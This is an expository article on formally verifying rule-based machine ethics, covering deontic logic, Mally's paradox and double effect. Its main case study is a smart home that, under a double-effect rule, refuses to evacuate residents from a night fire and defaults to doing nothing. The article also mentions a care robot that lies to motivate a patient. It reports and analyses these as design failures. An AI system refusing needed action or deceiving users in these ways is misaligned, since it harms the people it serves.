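# Formal verification of rule-based machine ethics and the unforeseen consequences of its rules

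## Moral rules as programs, and what formal checking is

Machine ethics is the field that builds programs to reason about right and wrong. Some of these programs use explicit rules. A designer writes down in a logical language what is forbidden, how good or bad each outcome is, and which actions cause which effects. The program then computes which actions are permissible. The rules, utilities, goals and causal statements that a program receives for a situation make up its ethical encoding.

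A computer can check what follows from moral rules encoded in logic. Designers have needed such checks because their rules have repeatedly had consequences they did not intend. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home that would not evacuate its residents from a fire at night because it would have had to switch on the lights. Formal verification means showing by mathematical or logical methods that a system meets a specification written in logic. It catches only some of these unintended consequences.

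### Explicit rules and learned behaviour

The field takes its main classification from the philosopher James Moor, who published it in 2006. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) restates it, defining an ethical impact agent as any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, even a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. A cash machine is an implicit ethical agent because its designers built it to hand over the right amount of money, though it contains no representation of honesty or theft. An explicit ethical agent applies general principles to the situation at hand and works out a resolution when they conflict. In Moor's phrase, such agents act from ethics, not merely according to it. Normal adult humans are full ethical agents, with consciousness and free will. Moor conceded that the line between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a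 matter of degree.

Explicit agents exist outside fiction, though there were few in 2018. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) credits the first to Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech, which designed an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons. The governor intercepted any command that involved lethal force, compared the situation with a list of prohibitions and obligations, and vetoed the command if it broke a prohibition or left an obligation unmet.

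Arkin's governor is top-down, meaning that people supply the principles and the program applies them. A bottom-up system learns ethical behaviour from data. Hybrid systems learn part of what they need and then reason with it explicitly. GenEth, for example, uses professional ethicists' verdicts on particular cases to learn a readable principle for comparing two actions.

Today's language models get most of their conduct bottom-up, through training on human or AI feedback. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, point out that such training can strongly discourage a behaviour and still leave some probability that it occurs, whereas a formal invariant rules out a condition entirely, at least within the modelled system. They want to add explicit rules to the training and the decisions of such models, and their demonstration program shows that these rules can be simple. Each rule has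 a priority, such as 100 for protecting life and 50 for truthfulness. When an attacker asks where somebody is, telling the truth violates the rule on protecting life, while lying violates only the lower-priority rule on truthfulness, so the program ranks lying above telling the truth without needing a separate exception for attackers.

### Reading the formulas

Deontic logic is logic with operators for obligation, permission and prohibition. □p means that p is obligatory, and ◇p that p is permitted; many authors write O and P instead. Either operator can be defined in terms of the other. Something is permitted exactly when its opposite is not obligatory (◇p means ¬□¬p, where ¬ is "not"), and forbidden when its opposite is obligatory (□¬p). Logicians explain the operators through possible worlds, some of which are ideal, meaning that everything obligatory holds in them. □p is true if p holds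 in all the ideal worlds, and ◇p if p holds in at least one. The axioms of the standard system, which appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), guarantee that whatever is obligatory is also permitted, but not that it happens, since people break obligations.

Temporal logic describes change over time. Gp ("always p") means that p holds at every moment of a program's run, and Fp ("eventually p") means that p holds at some moment of the run. "Nothing bad happens" is written G¬bad, and "something good happens" is written F good.

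The arrow in p → q means "if p then q" in a weaker sense than the everyday one. This material conditional is false only when p is true and q is false, so it is equivalent to "not p, or q". It is true whenever p is false, whatever q may be, which logicians call vacuous truth. For example, "If the lift catches fire, the robot calls a nurse" is true of every robot in a hospital whose lift never catches fire, including robots that cannot call anyone.

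Vacuous truth also affects obligations. *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg, 2014) gives the example of a man who ought not to steal, □¬s. That norm alone implies □(s → p), "it ought to be that if he steals, he is punished", because he steals nothing in any ideal world, which makes the conditional vacuously true in all of them. By the same reasoning, it ought to be that if he steals, he gets a medal. Placing the operator inside the conditional, s → □p, blocks this inference, but that formula is vacuously true of anyone who does not in fact steal. The position of the box can therefore change what a norm commits its author to, especially when an obligation takes effect only after a breach.

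### The proposal of 2006

In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) used this kind of logic to develop a general method under which robots should perform only actions that "can be proved ethically permissible in a human-selected deontic logic". People first choose an ethical code, which can be utilitarian, Kantian or a blend; Bringsjord and colleagues express no preference. Engineers translate the code into formulas and add general truths about time and action and facts about the workplace, such as a hospital's floor plan. Every meaningful action must then be proved at least permissible. If the automated reasoning reaches no verdict, the robot suspends its behaviour and human overseers decide.

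Their central argument is that a proof gives stronger grounds for trusting a robot than testing does. Testing is inductive, so a robot can pass every trial and still misbehave the next time, whereas a proof covers every case that its premises cover. They also observe that ethicists already state theories as sentences and argue over them with logic, so a logical encoding stays close to how moral argument already works.

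Their example has two robots on a night shift in intensive care. R1 can switch off a patient's life support, which would free organs for five people on waiting lists. R2 can delay another patient's expensive pain medication to save money. Code J obliges R1 to end the life support, and J\* adds an obligation on R2 to delay the drug. Code O obliges R2 not to delay the drug, and O\* adds an obligation on R1 not to end the life support. The designers rank the four possible outcomes, with (+!!) for the one where both robots refrain. Of the four codes, only O\* provably leads to (+!!). Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015), in *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, proved the O\* result again in standard deontic logic with Hyper, an automatic theorem prover. They combined the rules with the statement that O\* is in force and with ◇¬(+!!), the claim that something other than the best outcome is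 permitted. Hyper took 2.596 seconds to show that these statements cannot all be true together.

The example has only two robots with one choice each, so anyone can confirm the result by eye. It shows that a machine can do the reasoning, but it is not evidence about real hospitals. Bringsjord and colleagues also had to assume that the robots fulfil their obligations, at least those of a specially stringent kind. The version for Hyper establishes that the best outcome occurs in every ideal world, which by definition is a world where the robots do as they should.

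Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledged several limits of their method. It did not yet cover situations in which a human colleague has already done wrong, and proofs are slow to find in richer logics. They also called the approach "impotent" where people cannot formulate a code at all, and recommended keeping robots out of life-or-death decisions in such cases.

### Provers, countermodel finders and model checkers

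A theorem prover searches for a chain of valid steps from a set of premises to a claim. In a small example from Bringsjord and colleagues, the premises are that Mary loves Tom and that whenever x loves y, y loves x. The claim is that Tom loves Mary. Supposing that he does not leads to a contradiction, because the premises together imply that he does, so the claim holds. Some provers run without help. With a proof assistant such as Isabelle/HOL, a person states definitions exactly and the software checks the proofs. Whether outsiders can follow a proof depends partly on its form. Many automatic provers use a technique called resolution, whose output Bringsjord and colleagues describe as "generally impenetrable to human beings". They asked for proofs that proceed by making and discharging suppositions, as mathematicians do.

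When a prover finds no proof, the claim may not follow from the premises, or the search may have been too short. A countermodel finder can show that the claim does not follow by producing a concrete situation in which all the premises hold and the claim fails. Without the premise that love is always returned, a countermodel is a world of two people where Mary loves Tom and he does not love her. In the hospital example, a countermodel under code O has R2 deliver the pain medication on time while R1 switches off the life support. R2 has met O's only obligation, and a patient is dead. This is possible because O places no obligation on R1, although it seems the more humane of the two codes.

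Model checking instead searches all the states that a finite model of a system can reach, to see whether a property written in temporal logic holds. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, who developed it in two independent efforts in the early 1980s, describe it in *Model Checking* (2009). Suppose two robots share a corridor with room for one. Each is either inside or outside, so there are four states, and the property is G¬(in₁ ∧ in₂), meaning that they are never both inside. If each robot may enter at any time, the checker returns a counterexample, a run in which both start outside, R1 enters, and then R2 enters. The designer can replay those steps to see what to repair. A program that keeps both robots out forever would pass the check, but it would be a poor repair. Detecting that fault requires a further property, G(waiting → F in), meaning that a waiting robot eventually gets in.

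The corridor has four states, but a system with n yes-or-no facts can have 2ⁿ. For twenty facts that is 1,048,576, about as many as a basic checker can manage if it stores each state separately. Compact representations and simplified models raise the limit far higher, but a checker can't find a problem that the simplified model leaves out.

### Verification and validation

Each of these tools compares something with a specification. Whether the specification is good is a separate question. Engineers therefore distinguish verification, which checks whether a rule was implemented correctly, from validation, which checks whether it is the right rule. In the hospital example, if a robot runs code J and switches off the life support, a prover can certify that the robot did what its code requires. The ranking of outcomes, which people wrote, rules J out. If they had ranked the outcomes differently,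 the same proofs would have led to a different choice of code.

The description of the world can also be wrong. Drechsler and Plump give the example of an assistant program that must not manipulate its user. The reasoner receives a yes-or-no entry for whether a piece of advice is manipulative. If the entry is wrong, the reasoner draws a logically correct conclusion from a false premise, and the proof remains valid.

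A common way to check that an encoding expresses people's values is stakeholder sign-off, in which those people read it and approve it. Its appeal is that people can read explicit rules, unlike the weights of a neural network. But they can approve a list of rules without approving everything that follows from it, and Dennis and Fisher use their smart home as a counterexample to the idea that sign-off is enough. They prefer to add scenarios, which involves describing a situation where people agree on the right action and checking that the program chooses it. This method covers only the scenarios somebody thinks of.

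### Why a short list of rules can surprise its author

People usually judge rules one at a time, against the cases each rule brings to mind, but consequences follow from all the rules combined with every fact in the model. The first of Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. Moor remarks that, taken literally, this law might oblige a household robot to leave home and travel the world preventing harm.

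Logic itself supplies an older and more exact case. In 1926 the Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally published the first formal system of deontic logic, as the foundation for an exact ethics. It rested on five principles. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mally’s Deontic Logic*, Lokhorst, Centrone and Minari (2026) give them in words, roughly as follows, where "A requires B" means "if A is the case, B is obligatory" and every "if" is the material conditional:

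1. If A requires B, and B implies C, then A requires C.
2. If A requires B and A requires C, then A requires both together.
3. A requires B exactly when it is obligatory that if A then B.
4. The unconditionally obligatory, U, is obligatory.
5. U does not require its own negation.

Together, the five principles entail that a thing is obligatory if and only if it is the case, though a reader could easily accept all five. U is obligatory by principle 4. "If A then A" is true whatever A is, so U implies it, and by principle 1 it is also obligatory. By principle 3, A then requires A, which means that if A is the case, A is obligatory. For the other direction, suppose that A is obligatory but false. Then "if A then not-U" is vacuously true, so by principle 1 not-U is obligatory. But then U requires its own negation, which contradicts principle 5. So whatever is obligatory is the case.

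Mally had noticed part of this. He called two of his theorems the most surprising of all because they seemed to equate being obligatory with being the case, and he defended them as truths about a special notion of correct willing. His book does not contain the general formula. Karl Menger pointed it out in 1939, thirteen years after the book, and added that it makes the sign for "ought" superfluous, since one can insert or delete the sign anywhere.

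Much of the problem comes from Mally's principle 1, under which, if A ought to be the case and "if A then B" happens to be true, B ought to be the case too. Standard deontic logic allows this inference only if the conditional is itself obligatory or provable. Suppose that if John has stolen, he ought to go to jail, and that John is so ill that he will die if he is jailed. Principle 1 then implies that if John has stolen, he ought to die.

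## The smart home that would not evacuate at night

Mally's principles failed through logic alone, whereas the smart home that Dennis and Fisher describe failed because it combined an ethical rule with ordinary facts about lamps and fires. They wanted the house to evacuate its residents in a fire and switch on the lights if people needed them to see, but the program classed this as impermissible after dark. The problem surprised them when they ran into it while developing a working system, even though they had written the encoding themselves.

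The ethical rule was the principle of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains that this principle sometimes permits causing a harm as a foreseen but unintended side effect of doing good, even though causing the same harm as a means to the same good would be wrong. The usual examples involve serious harms such as a death. A bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill one, because the one death does nothing to save the five. The principle does not permit pushing a man into the trolley's path to stop it, because the harm to him is what saves them.

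Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, turned this principle into a logical formula. They worried that a robot that only optimises might cause considerable harm whenever the final result was good enough. Their software library, HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents), therefore offers several ethical principles, including utilitarianism and double effect. Given a description of a situation and a principle, it computes whether each action is permissible. The smart home ran on Juno, a reimplementation of HERA inside MCAPL, a framework for writing and model checking agent programs.

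### The encoding

Dennis and Fisher printed a simplified version of their model. The house has two actions, `turn_lights_on` and `evacuation_attempt`, and there is one background fact, `fire`. Five consequences may or may not hold: `lights_on`, `people_can_see`, `people_leave_house`, `people_are_safe` and `danger_in_house`. Four mechanisms connect them, with := meaning "is true exactly when", ∨ meaning "or" and ∧ meaning "and":

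- `lights_on := turn_lights_on`
- `people_can_see := lights_on ∨ daylight`
- `people_leave_house := evacuation_attempt ∧ people_can_see`
- `people_are_safe := people_leave_house ∨ ¬danger_in_house`

The designer gives two consequences a utility. Having the lights on counts −1, because it uses resources, and people being safe counts +10. The designer also lists the intended result of each action. The intended result of an evacuation attempt is that people leave the house, and the intended result of turning on the lights is that the lights are on.

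The program uses the but-for test of causation to tell a means from a side effect. If x and y both hold, x is a but-for cause of y (x ⇝ y) when y would not hold if x alone were false. If x is itself a consequence, the program first removes x's mechanism, so that it can treat `lights_on` as false even though the house has turned the lights on. It then recalculates everything further down the causal chain.

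The but-for test does not count an act as a cause of harm if something else would have caused the same harm anyway. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a sinking boat whose crew can save three passengers by throwing the biggest passenger overboard. He would drown anyway if the boat sank, so throwing him overboard is not a but-for cause of his death, and HERA's version of double effect permits it.

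An action a is permissible if it meets five conditions, which in words are as follows:

1. The action itself is not bad: u(a) ≥ 0, where u is the utility.
2. Nothing that the action intends is bad: u(c) ≥ 0 for every intended consequence c.
3. Something that it intends is good: u(c) > 0 for at least one intended consequence c.
4. Nothing bad is a means to something good: there are no x and y with x ⇝ y, u(x) < 0 and u(y) > 0.
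5. The utilities of all the consequences that hold add up to more than zero.

### Four options, by night and by day

Dennis and Fisher count four options: turning on the lights, attempting an evacuation, doing both and doing neither. The printed model leaves a few things open, so a calculation by hand needs some assumptions. Here daylight is a second background fact, a fire always means danger in the house, and anything without a stated utility counts 0. Möllney (2019), in *Berechnung von Gründen unter verschiedenen ethischen Prinzipien*, a bachelor's thesis on HERA, treats an action's missing utility in the same way. With a fire burning, the mechanisms give these results:

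| Time and option | Lights on | People can see | People leave | People safe | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night, neither | no | no | no | no | 0 |
| Night, lights only | yes | yes | no | no | −1 |
| Night, evacuation only | no | no | no | no | 0 |
| Night, both | yes | yes | yes | yes | 9 |
| Day, neither | no | yes | no | no | 0 |
| Day, lights only | yes | yes | no | no | −1 |
| Day, evacuation only | no | yes | yes | yes | 10 |
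| Day, both | yes | yes | yes | yes | 9 |

A utilitarian reasoner picks the option with the highest total utility. It would evacuate with the lights on at night and without them by day, which is what Dennis and Fisher wanted their house to do.

Double effect gives a different answer at night, which they trace to condition 4. If the lights had stayed off under the option of doing both, people could not have seen to leave, and with danger in the house they would not have been safe. The lights being on is therefore a but-for cause of people being safe. Because it is also a bad consequence, counted as −1, it is a bad means to a good end. Condition 4 rules the option out, and no other option gets anybody out of the house at night. The total of 9 makes no difference, because an action has to meet all five conditions.

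During the day, the lights pass the same test. If they had stayed off, people would still have seen by daylight and left. The lights are not a but-for cause of anything that matters, so the downside of turning them on is only a side effect. Someone who simulated a fire at noon would find nothing wrong with condition 4, even if the house switched on every lamp, because the condition rules out the lights only when people need them.

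A test at night without a fire would not reveal the failure to evacuate either. Without a fire, people are safe whether the lights are on or off, so the lights are not a cause of their safety. The two background facts, fire and daylight, allow four situations, and the home fails to evacuate people only when there is a fire and no daylight. A computer can check all four quickly, but somebody has to think of daylight as relevant to a rule about harm.

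Condition 4 was working as designed. In one of HERA's original examples, a care robot tries to get an elderly man, Mr Smith, to exercise by falsely telling him that it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. His false belief counts −1. It motivates him to exercise and he becomes healthy, which counts +5. The lie passes the other four conditions, but condition 4 forbids it because the false belief is a means to his health. Lindner and colleagues present this as a case where double effect forbids something that utilitarianism permits.

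In the burning house, too, something that counts as −1 leads through two neutral steps to something good, so if the formula rules out the lie, it must also rule out the lamp. Most people would say that the lie wrongs Mr Smith and that an electricity bill wrongs nobody, but the model can only record each as −1. In HERA's version of the trolley problem, the death of the one person on the side track is also −1. Condition 5 includes that number in a total, but condition 4 depends only on its sign, so a doctrine that philosophers use for grave harms applies just as strictly to a lamp.

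### The model as printed

The diagnosis explains the refusal at night, but the simplified model does not quite match the story. Under all five conditions, every option fails both by day and at night, as the middle column below shows. The last column shows what happens if the house intends only safety.

| Time and option | Conditions failed, intentions as printed | Conditions failed, safety as the only aim |
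|---|---|---|
| Night, neither | 3, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Night, lights only | 2, 3, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Night, evacuation only | 3, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Night, both | 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| Day, neither | 3, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Day, lights only | 2, 3, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Day, evacuation only | 3 | none |
| Day, both | 2, 3 | none |

The printed intentions cause two problems. First, the listed intention of turning on the lights is that the lights are on, which has a utility of −1, so any option that includes this action breaks condition 2 whether or not the lights help anyone. Second, the listed intention of an evacuation attempt is only that people leave the house, which has no stated utility. The +10 is assigned to people being safe, which is not a listed intention of either action. No option therefore has a good intended consequence, so condition 3 forbids an evacuation even in daylight.

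The last column follows a rule from the earlier Juno paper, *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021), by Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues. They had found that users struggled to say what each action was for, since this takes a good grasp of the causal network, so they had the user name the goals of the whole system instead, such as `safe`. Juno then counts a consequence as a goal of an action if it is a system goal and the action causes it. They designed this rule for a Kantian reasoner, but it can also supply the intentions for double effect. For the option of doing both actions, the table pools their intentions. With these intentions, the house may evacuate by day, and only condition 4 prevents it from evacuating with the lights on at night. The authors' diagnosis is therefore correct for a model with sensible intentions, although the published intentions obscure it.

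The formula for condition 2 also differs from the prose describing it. Dennis and Fisher write that intended consequences must have a utility of at least zero, but the formula requires more than zero. That would forbid any action with a neutral intended consequence, such as people leaving the house. It may be a misprint, since the formula in the 2017 version allows zero.

The difference in condition 4 is harder to put down to a slip of a symbol. In prose, no negative consequence may be the means to a positive one. The formula requires that whatever a negative consequence causes is itself negative:

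∀x, y. (x ⇝ y ∧ 0 > u(x)) → 0 > u(y)

This formula also bars a negative consequence from causing a neutral one, so turning on the lights at night breaks condition 4 as soon as people can see, even if nobody tries to leave. Harmless details can also change the result. Suppose a designer adds that the electricity meter turns when the lights are on, and gives this a utility of 0. With safety as the only aim, doing both by day was permissible before the addition. Now the formula forbids it, because the lights, which have a utility of −1, cause a neutral event. HERA's original formula rules out only a negative cause with a positive effect, so adding the meter would not change its result.

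Condition 5 also changed between the two versions. Lindner and colleagues add up only the consequences that the action causes, while Dennis and Fisher add up every consequence that holds. If the house switches on the lights at night when there is no fire, people are safe anyway, so the second method gives −1 + 10 = 9 and the action passes. The first method gives −1 and the action fails. In a fire, each option that gets people out has the same total under both methods, so this change did not stop the evacuation, but the second method counts good consequences toward an action's total even if they would have happened without it.

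Some pieces of the model are missing. `daylight` appears in a mechanism but not in any list of variables, and `danger_in_house` has no mechanism, although every consequence should have exactly one. The definition also allows exactly one action per option, yet the options in the text include both turning on the lights and attempting an evacuation, as well as doing neither. Under that restriction, the house could take only one of these actions at night, and neither alone would get anyone out, so it would fail for a reason unrelated to ethics.

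*Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis's slides for a 2021 workshop talk, gives a fuller version. It adds the missing mechanism, that a fire causes danger in the house, and two more utilities. Leaving the house counts −1, and being able to see counts 0 or 2 depending on the context. Both utilities extend the problem beyond fires at night. If leaving the house is bad and is also the means of making people safe, then condition 4 forbids evacuating at noon as well. The 2021 paper avoids this by setting the cost of leaving to 0 whenever there is a fire. If seeing counts 2, then on an ordinary evening with no fire the lights are a bad means (−1) to a good end (+2), so a house that follows double effect would leave its residents in the dark, which a test of an ordinary evening would reveal.

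All of these results are calculated from the printed model, so they do not show that the running program had the same gaps. Dennis and Fisher call the printed model simplified, and shortening it may have introduced some of the gaps. Juno's code is public in the MCAPL Project's *mcapl/mcapl* repository, and Dennis and Fisher give `juno/smarthome` as the directory for the smart home.

### What the 2021 proof covered

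Three years before this case was published, Dennis and colleagues proved that a Juno smart home always evacuates in a fire. Their proof was sound, but it did not cover the agent in this case, which did not evacuate at night.

Their paper was about changing contexts. A designer can attach a condition to part of an encoding, such as "if it is day" or "if there is a fire", and the program updates its utilities, goals and facts whenever the condition holds. By day, for example, it adds the fact that people can see. At night residents gain nothing from seeing and are worse off awake. Since users might want to change such settings themselves, the authors wanted a way to check that no combination of contexts would override something important. They chose this safety property:

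G(B(fire) → F D(evacuate))

B means that the agent believes something, and D means that it has attempted an action. The property is that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts an evacuation. The model checker examined every combination of contexts and every sequence of changes between them, and the property held for two agents, one utilitarian and one Kantian.

The utilitarian result follows from the default model's values, which are 50 for being safe and −1 for using electricity. The Kantian agent follows the rule that nobody may serve merely as a means. In Juno, this forbids an action if some step towards its goal affects a person who does not benefit from the goal. For example, the agent may switch on a games console to keep the children quiet while a parent wraps the children's Christmas presents, because the children benefit from the presents, but it may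 not switch on the console so that the parent can watch television. The rule permits evacuation because the residents benefit from being safe.

But the Kantian rule can only veto actions. On a quiet evening it would permit both evacuating the house and turning on the lights, without ranking one above the other. The utilitarian reasoner therefore chooses among the actions the Kantian rule has left. Both proofs depend on this last utilitarian step, and they are little evidence of how the same house would behave under a different ethical theory.

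The property is also weaker than it looks. It only requires the house to attempt an evacuation, so an attempt in the dark would satisfy it even if nobody could see to leave. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a house that refused to evacuate at night and waited for sunrise would satisfy the property on any run where the sun came up in time. The checker would still catch the double effect agent, because it also considers runs where the fire burns and the night never ends.

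The 2021 encoding also assigned the −1 utility to a separate variable, `electricity consumed`, whereas the 2024 model assigns it to the lights being on. Under double effect, this placement can decide whether the bad effect is a means or a side effect. It doesn't change the utilitarian total, so a designer who had worked only with the utilitarian agent would have had no reason to notice it.

Juno also needs a rule for when its reasoner permits no action, and in that case the agent does nothing. Dennis and colleagues showed that every action the agent performs is one its reasoner has judged permissible, except `do_nothing`. Doing nothing is often a cautious fallback for a robot that might otherwise act rashly, but in a fire at night it means that the house does nothing while its residents are in danger, and the reasoner never has to judge this inaction permissible.

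It's not clear that double effect would permit doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues model refraining as an action with no direct consequences, and their table of results lists double effect as "not applicable" to it. Möllney applied the five conditions to refraining in the trolley problem anyway. It failed condition 3, because the bystander who refrains intends nothing good, and condition 5, because the total came to −4. Doing nothing in the burning house fails the same two conditions. On that reading, the principle forbids everything the house can do, so the default determines what it does.

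### What the designers had overlooked

Dennis and Fisher write that they had not realized condition 4 would apply, "because we had not fully grasped the conditions for PDE reasoning" (PDE is the principle of double effect). They add that the example looked straightforward, and that many people without training in the consequences of logical rules might also have missed the problem.

Yet they had already applied this condition to a smart home before writing the Juno paper. *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems*, a 2018 conference poster by the same four people (Bentzen, Lindner, Dennis and Fisher), sets out all five conditions of double effect and applies them to a video game. Playing is bad for the child but makes the child quiet, which is good. The poster correctly concludes that the house should leave the game off, because turning it on would use a bad effect to obtain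 a good one, which condition 4 forbids.

In the video game case, the bad effect leads directly to the good one, and the example is meant to draw attention to the bad effect. In the fire, three mechanisms lie between the lights and people's safety, and the −1 only accounts for electricity, which nobody would think of as a harm. This probably hid the fault. Dennis's 2021 slides may offer another clue. They already include the smart home that would not evacuate, but they summarise double effect as requiring a positive balance and no intended bad consequences, which leaves out the rule about means. Anyone working from that summary would look for the fault in the house's intentions or its arithmetic.

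Dennis and Fisher report that, even after the cause was found, the team that wrote the Juno paper could not agree on a satisfactory solution. The two of them now lean towards treating the electricity as a further effect of the lights being on.

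## Repairing the smart home rule: when is a harm a means?

The repair that Dennis and Fisher lean towards keeps the principle of double effect and changes the description of the house. Having the lights on becomes neutral, and a separate consequence, here named `resources_used`, takes over the utility of −1. It needs a mechanism of its own:

`resources_used := lights_on`

Electricity use is now a side effect of having the lights on. If `resources_used` alone were false, the lights would stay on and people would still see, leave and reach safety, so using the resources is not a but-for cause of anything good. The lights are still a but-for cause of people's safety, but their utility is now 0, so they are no longer a bad means. Evacuating with the lights on at night therefore meets condition 4, the rule against bad means to good ends, under both HERA's formula and the stricter one that Dennis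 and Fisher printed.

That alone does not get anyone out, because the printed model has other faults. A designer would also have to make these changes:

- People's safety must become an intended consequence, because both printed intentions are worth 0 after the repair and condition 3 requires a good one.
- Condition 2 must accept intended consequences worth exactly 0, as its prose version does. Otherwise the designer has to delete both printed intentions.
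- An option must be able to combine two actions, daylight must appear among the background facts, and fire must cause danger.

Evacuating with the lights on then scores −1 + 10 = 9 and passes all five conditions. Trying to evacuate in the dark still fails, because nobody gets out and the total is 0.

The repair also helps on the ordinary evening in Dennis's slides, where being able to see is worth 2, provided that seeing is one of the house's goals. It doesn't fix the other negative value in those slides, the −1 for leaving the house, because leaving is a means to safety. The designer would have to move that −1 to a consequence of leaving, perhaps a variable for the residents' inconvenience, and do the same for every other negative value assigned to a means to something good.

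During the day, the repaired rule still permits the house to evacuate with every lamp lit, although leaving the lamps off would save electricity. This is because its five conditions apply to each option separately. A traditional Catholic formulation of the doctrine of double effect, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that someone who could achieve the good effect without the bad one should do so. HERA's version leaves this out.

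### The same move with a trolley

The repair treats the lamp as neutral and its cost as a later effect. A designer can describe pushing a man in front of a trolley in the same way:

- `body_on_track := push`
- `trolley_stops := body_on_track`
- `five_survive := trolley_stops`
- `man_dies := body_on_track`

Suppose the man's death counts −1 and the five people's survival +5, in line with HERA's numbers for the trolley problem. Everything else counts 0, and the only intended consequence is that the five survive. The push is neutral in itself and its intention is good, so it meets the first three conditions. It also meets condition 4. With `man_dies` set to false, the body is still on the track, so the trolley stops and the five survive. The death is therefore not a but-for cause of the rescue. The total is 4, which satisfies condition 5, so the reasoner permits the push.

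If the designer had attached the −1 to `body_on_track` instead, condition 4 would have forbidden the action. Both models predict the same events and give the same total.

The same thing happens with HERA's lying robot. If we treat Mr Smith's false belief as neutral and assign the −1 to a further consequence, that the robot has wronged him, then the lie passes all five conditions with a total of 4.

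Whether the benefit could occur without the harm doesn't distinguish the smart home case from the trolley case, so it doesn't support the repair. A lamp could in principle light the hall without using electricity, but an unusually sturdy man could also in principle stop a trolley and live. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) argues that formalising a situation is as complex as formalising the moral rule, and here the description of the situation decides the verdict.

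### Cheaper repairs

Dennis and Fisher could have made the evacuation permissible in other ways. The simplest is to give the lights a utility of 0 and add no new variable. The night evacuation then scores 10 and is permitted, and the push and the lie stay forbidden if their harms remain assigned to the means. But this removes the reason to save electricity, because in a daytime fire a utilitarian reasoner would score 10 with the lights on or off. Juno's contexts allow a compromise in which the designer sets the lights' utility to 0 only during a fire. The designer would then have to anticipate other emergencies, such as a gas leak or a resident's fall on the stairs, and write an exception for each.

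Another option is to exempt trivial harms from condition 4. This brings the program closer to the doctrine, which concerns grave harms. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that surgeons amputate limbs to save lives and that a dentist may probe for the place that hurts, and both cause harm as a means. But the lamp, the false belief and the death all count as −1, so any threshold that exempts the lamp also exempts the death. A designer could rescale the utilities, with −1,000 for a death and a threshold at −100, though the value of people's safety would have to rise to match. Condition 4 also tests each consequence separately, so it would exempt two harms of −75 but not one harm of −150.

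The rule could use a ratio instead of a fixed threshold, for example by allowing a harmful means if the good it produces is at least eight times as large as the harm. The evacuation would pass at 10 to 1, while the push and the lie would fail at 5 to 1. However, the rule would also allow pushing one man to save nine, and the comparison assumes that the numbers in three separate models are on the same scale.

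The last alternative is to drop double effect and add up utilities. The house then evacuates day and night, as its designers wanted. But the same reasoner also pushes the man, because pushing scores 4 and refraining scores 0, and lies to Mr Smith, because lying scores 4 and leaving him unhealthy scores −5.

The table compares these options, assuming that the house's goal is safety and that the other faults in its model have been corrected. In every row except the second, the harm of the push is assigned to the body being on the track.

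| Rule | Evacuate at night with lights on | Push the man | Lie to Mr Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original condition 4 | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Harm moved downstream | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Lights cost nothing | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
| Harms of −1 exempt | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Good at least eight times the harm | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
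| Utilitarian sum | permitted | permitted | permitted |

For the smart home alone, exempting harms that are trivial on a sensible scale seems the best of these repairs, because the doctrine was never about harms like an electricity bill. But neither this exemption nor the ratio stops a designer from moving a death further down the causal chain.

### The problem of closeness

The same difficulty appears in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967), which discusses an operation that crushes a child's skull to save a woman in labour. Defenders of the doctrine condemned the operation as intentional killing. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had objected that the child's death is not strictly a means to saving the mother, so the doctrine's defenders ought to treat it as a foreseen side effect. Foot thought this reading would make nonsense of the doctrine, because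 the crushing and the death are much too close for one to be intended and the other not.

Foot illustrates the point with explorers trapped in a flooding cave by a fat man stuck in its mouth. They have a stick of dynamite. If they used it on him, they might say that they did not want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Foot expects defenders of the doctrine to reject this excuse, but asks what criterion of closeness they could use to do so.

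In one version of her story, the man's head is inside the cave and he will drown with the others. In another, it is outside and rescuers will eventually free him. If the −1 is assigned to his death, the explorers pass HERA's test in both versions. In the first, the blast is not a but-for cause of his death because he would die anyway, like the passenger in the sinking boat. In the second, the blast does cause his death, but his death does not open the cave.

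Bennett (1980), in *Morality and Consequences*, raised the difficulty for one of the doctrine's best-known examples. A terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, whereas a tactical bomber hits a military target and foresees that civilians nearby will die. The doctrine is supposed to condemn only the terror bomber. Bennett argued that the terror bomber's plan strictly requires only that the civilians look dead for long enough to demoralise the enemy, so their actual deaths are not part of the plan.

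The problem can also arise without a causal chain. In an example from *Plans and their Accomplishment*, a gunman is told to kill the first mammal he sees in a zoo at night, and that mammal is the zookeeper. He pleads that he intended only to kill a mammal. Stuchlik (2021), in *The Closeness Problem*, traces such cases to how finely one can divide intentions. If an agent almost never has to intend the harm itself, the doctrine forbids very little without a criterion for what is too close to the harm to count as incidental.

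### Proposed answers and their costs

Some defenders accept the fine divisions. In a case from *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994), a man's only defence against an attacker is a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian usually credited with the doctrine, would accept that the man can intend only to incapacitate his attacker, even though he knows the flames will kill. This keeps the theory simple, but the explorers with the dynamite can make the same argument.

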